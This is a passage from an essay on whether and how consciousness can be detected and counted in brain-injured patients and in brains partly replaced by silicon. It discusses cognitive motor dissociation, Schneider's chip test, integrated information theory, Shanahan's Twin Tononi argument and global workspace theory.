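In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues described a woman whose doctors thought she was awake but unaware. They put her in an fMRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) recounts that the active areas of her brain were indistinguishable from those of healthy volunteers doing the same. Neurologists now call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. It is the closest real counterpart of Searle's third variation, in which the patient is conscious but paralysed.

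*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults with severe brain injuries from six centres. Of these, 241 did not respond to commands at the bedside. When researchers gave them tasks such as imagining opening and closing a hand, 60 of the 241 (25 per cent) produced the right brain activity on fMRI, EEG or both.

This is strong evidence about the 60 patients who passed, because they had to understand an instruction and keep carrying it out for minutes, and the researchers had set high thresholds to avoid false alarms. A failure is much weaker evidence, since only 43 (38 per cent) of another 112 patients, who could visibly follow commands or speak, passed the scanner tests. Hawkins mentions a woman who failed such a test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

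A rough calculation shows how little a failure should change a doctor's mind. Suppose that nobody passes by accident, and that patients who can secretly follow commands pass as often as those who do so openly. If the doctor first thought there was a 25 per cent chance that a patient could follow commands, the chance after a failed test would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.62}{0.25 \times 0.62 + 0.75} \approx 0.17.$$

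The overall figure of 25 per cent is also uncertain. The study included only patients who had reached a specialist centre. The centres used different methods, and the share of patients who passed ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between them. Patients who passed the fMRI test were hardly more likely than others to pass the EEG test. Some of the 241 had also shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, so the study did not find that a quarter of apparently unconscious people are conscious.

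A scanner could help the original subject in the second variation too, if the surgeons had used a bypass. Searle's patient can still hear the doctors, so they could say, "If you are going blind, imagine playing tennis." The voice might deny any trouble while the living tissue showed the pattern for tennis. Searle's stipulation that outward behaviour stays the same does not cover brain scans. The test would not work if the chips had replaced neurons one for one, because the remaining neurons would fire as they do in a healthy person.

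It also would not show the doctors whether the silicon controller was conscious. The controller already follows instructions openly, and activity in its circuits would show only how it did so. With human patients, researchers first learn what the brain does when people can report their experience, then look for the same activity in patients who cannot. Those patients' brains may be damaged, but they are made of the same kind of tissue, so the activity probably has the same connection with consciousness. Nobody has made such a comparison for chips, because there is no chip whose reports of experience we already have reason to trust.

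### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed getting trustworthy reports about chips by putting them inside a person who is already conscious. She described the test in a TED talk and in a statement that Schwitzgebel published on his blog in 2016. You stay awake and attend carefully to your experience while surgeons use a chip to replace a part of your brain that contributes to consciousness. If part of your visual field disappears, you will probably notice, and the loss would suggest that the chip is made of the wrong material. One failure might be the engineers' fault, but if they tried for years without success, Schneider thinks we should perhaps conclude that the material cannot give rise to consciousness. If nothing disappears, the material can support consciousness, at least in the right surroundings. An artificial system made from such chips might still lack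 the right organisation.

Schneider does not assume that the chip copies every neuron exactly, so the rest of the brain might receive different signals and react to them. Her patient can also still control their voice and report a loss. The test could therefore detect some failures that the doctors in Searle's second variation would miss.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that a pass should not convince the people who wanted the test, which they call the audience problem. Anyone who distrusts the reports of a fully silicon patient has no good reason to trust the reports made shortly before the last replacement. Schwitzgebel later made the same argument against Chalmers. Someone who already believes that silicon can be conscious would not have this worry, but doesn't need the test.

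Schneider considered a "sham" chip that tricks the rest of the brain into reporting experiences that are not there. She thought building one would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so we would know about it, and she jokingly proposed a global ban. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that no deception is necessary, because an accurate copy of a brain region would send the usual signals during introspection. This seems right for any chip that works well, so passing the test is weak evidence for someone who started out doubtful.

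A reader commenting on Schneider's statement raised a different problem, which concerns failed tests. If surgeons replaced part of your brain with living tissue from a friend's and you lost some of your vision, you could not conclude that the tissue was incapable of supporting consciousness. It might even be supporting a consciousness other than yours. Similarly, the chip test can show only whether *your* consciousness continues, not whether the chip hosts another. The objection is very close to Dennett's reply to Searle. Schwitzgebel agreed with the reader but thought the objection was "maybe not fatal" to what Schneider intended.

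How much the possibility of a second consciousness matters depends on the chip. One that replaced a small part of the visual cortex would probably be too simple to have a consciousness of its own, so a missing patch of vision would still suggest that the chip had failed. A chip that replaced a whole hemisphere might be complex enough, so even a long series of failures would not justify Schneider's conclusion that the material cannot give rise to consciousness. If that chip also controlled speech, a pass would be ambiguous too, because the report that nothing was missing might come from the second consciousness.

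### Counting minds with integrated information theory

If no test can settle the matter by itself, a theory might. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, is unusual in offering a rule for where one conscious subject ends and another begins. Its central quantity, $\Phi$, measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, explain how to calculate it. You divide the system in two, cut the connections between the halves, and measure how much information is lost. You then repeat this for every possible division and keep the smallest loss. In simplified form,

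$$\Phi(S) = \min_{P}\, D(S, S_P),$$

where $S_P$ is the system $S$ after you cut it along the division $P$, and $D$ measures the difference that the cut makes. Two computers on opposite sides of a room with no cable between them have $\Phi = 0$ when taken together, because separating them changes nothing.

Roughly, a system is a complex if it has more integrated information ($\Phi$) than any other system that shares parts with it. Each complex is a separate subject, and its level of consciousness depends on its $\Phi$. Your brain and your neighbour's therefore don't form an additional subject together, because each brain has far more integrated information than the pair.

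Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, though the theory does not rule out consciousness in silicon. Neurons are densely connected in loops, so the state of each depends on a great many others, whereas a transistor in an ordinary computer responds to only a few others at a time, whatever program is running. The hardware would therefore form many tiny complexes with almost no consciousness.

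These claims allow us to work out what the theory implies for a half-replaced brain, though the answers are estimates and not calculations. Let $N$ be the remaining neurons, $C$ the silicon, and $N \cup C$ the two together. If

$$\Phi(N \cup C) > \Phi(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(N \cup C) > \Phi(C),$$

there is one main subject, which depends on both. If $\Phi(N)$ and $\Phi(C)$ are each greater than $\Phi(N \cup C)$, there are two.

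Suppose first that the surgeons replace half of the neurons with small physical devices, connected to each other and to the remaining neurons as before. All the loops survive, so the whole brain should still be more integrated than either half. The patient would remain one subject, partly made of silicon. This assumes that each device counts as a single element, as a neuron does. If the theory had to be applied to the transistors inside each device, the answer might be different.

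Now suppose that each replaced neuron becomes part of a simulation on an ordinary computer, which exchanges signals with the remaining neurons. The physical loops between the replaced neurons disappear. Halfway through the replacement, the living neurons would still form a complex, but a less integrated one, and the computer would add almost no consciousness. The original subject would fade without a second one appearing, and by the end practically no consciousness would remain. This is the no-consciousness reading, except that the subject would never be horrified by the fading, because the remaining neurons would fire as usual.

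In a bypass, few connections link the controller to the living tissue, so cutting them would lose little information and $\Phi(N \cup C)$ would be low. If the controller were an ordinary computer, the original subject would be the only one. If its artificial neurons were physically connected in loops like a brain's, there would be two subjects, as the new-consciousness reading requires. The body would behave the same way in both cases.

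The rule also implies that a second subject could appear abruptly as a brain is split. If a surgeon cut the corpus callosum one fibre at a time, the whole brain would at first have the highest $\Phi$, and there would be one subject. At some point its $\Phi$ would have to drop below that of the separate hemispheres, and cutting one more fibre would then result in two subjects. This jump is hard to believe for the same reason that Chalmers gives against the sudden disappearance of experience. BT's results suggest that any such point could come very late, but they concern behaviour and do not measure $\Phi$.

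Nobody could calculate $\Phi$ exactly for a human brain, because a system of $n$ elements can be divided into two groups in $2^{n-1} - 1$ ways, which is more than $10^{29}$ for only 100 elements. Moon and Pae add that the theory does not always determine whether to look at molecules, neurons or larger areas, since two scales might have equally high values. Even if the theory is true, these problems make it very hard to count the minds in a real patient.

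### Twin Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2015) uses gradual replacement to challenge the claim that a simulated brain would not be conscious. He imagines tiny robots secretly transferring Tononi's neurons and their connections into a simulation on an ordinary computer. The result, Twin Tononi, behaves exactly as Tononi would, still defending integrated information theory and insisting that he is conscious.

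Then somebody shows Twin Tononi an accurate scan of his own head, in which all the biological neurons are inactive. He could refuse to believe the scan, but he would be wrong. He could accept that he is not conscious, but Tononi and Koch say that their own consciousness is the one thing they are certain of, and Twin Tononi reasons as they do. Shanahan thinks the twin would have to give up his view that a simulated brain cannot be conscious. The real Tononi must then say that his twin is wrong to think himself conscious. But the twin's certainty has the same kind of causes as Tononi's, so it is unclear why we should believe Tononi over his twin.

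Shanahan also argues that, although the theory says people are conscious because their brains have high $\Phi$, nobody says "I am conscious" because they have measured their $\Phi$. A brain with the same organisation but low $\Phi$ would produce the same statement. It is therefore hard to see how Tononi's statement could express knowledge while his twin's expresses nothing.

Tononi could answer that he knows he is conscious by having experiences, not by examining what causes his words. This is a reasonable defence of his own certainty, but it gives other people no reason to believe him over his twin, and scientists confirm theories of consciousness largely by asking people what they experience. Shanahan has shown that nothing anyone in a simulated brain would say supports the theory's claim about computers. He has not shown that the twin is conscious, since a defender of the theory can consistently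 say the twin is mistaken.

Shanahan also tries to show that people do not really believe the claim. Suppose Tononi could be moved into the computer, tortured there, and then returned to his biological brain with no memory of it. According to the theory, nobody would feel any pain, so a believer should accept $10,000 to go through this. Shanahan expects that no one would, however committed or poor. He is probably right, but refusing does not prove that a person secretly rejects the theory, because someone who was 95 per cent sure of it might still turn down a 5 per cent chance of being tortured.

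### What would a functionalist count?

Shanahan notes that, on a functionalist theory, consciousness would persist throughout the replacement. The patient would be one subject at every stage because the pattern of causes and effects would stay the same, whether the artificial neurons were separate devices or parts of a simulation.

To count subjects, a functionalist needs to say which pattern matters and how many copies of it are running. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to processes such as memory, speech and planning. A functionalist who accepted this could count workspaces. A healthy brain would have one, and TJ might have two that overlap, since what her left hand felt could guide that hand but not her speech. In a bypass, the living tissue and the controller could each have a workspace, although a controller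 that looked up every response in a table would have none.

The two theories imply the following about patients whose operation is half finished or whose own brain is still awake during a bypass. "Wired chips" are artificial neurons with physical connections like those of the brain.

| Operation | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Part-by-part replacement with wired chips | One subject | One subject |
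| Part-by-part replacement with a simulation on an ordinary computer | One subject, who is fading | One subject, who is not fading |
| Bypass with wired chips | Two subjects | Two subjects |
| Bypass with a brain simulation on an ordinary computer | One subject | Two subjects |
| Bypass with a lookup table | One subject | One subject |

The theories disagree about cases where an ordinary computer simulates the brain. Even if the doctors in the bypass case knew how every part of the controller worked, they could count one mind or two depending on which theory they accepted, so their count could be no more reliable than that theory.

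### Can a theory move from people to chips?

Researchers can test both theories on people, but success in those tests would not show which theory is right about computers. In a healthy waking brain, neurons are connected in physical loops and information is widely available. Both features seem to break down in deep sleep. If the isolated hemispheres that Colombo and colleagues recorded are unconscious, both theories can explain why. A computer that simulates a brain would have the organisation without the physical loops, and no human brain has that combination. This is a more specific form of Papineau's problem, that the physical and structural properties behind pain always occur together in people.

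The markers that doctors use are even harder to transfer to a chip. The slope of an EEG is useful because, in human brains, slow waves accompany silent neurons. A chip could be conscious without producing those waves, or an engineer could make an unconscious chip produce whatever signal a doctor was looking for. A theory has a better chance of transferring, because it is supposed to identify what consciousness depends on and not just a sign of it.

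Human evidence can still rule out some theories. If patients clearly reported rich experiences while their brains had very little integration, that would be strong evidence against integrated information theory in people and would leave little reason to trust it about chips. Solid evidence that an isolated hemisphere was conscious with no information widely available inside it would count against global workspace theory. But if two theories survive all such tests and differ only about computers, putting a computer into a patient would not decide between them, any more than Papineau's prosthesis could show whether silicon feels pain. Scientists would have to choose on other grounds, such as which theory better explains why the property it links to consciousness should produce experience at all.
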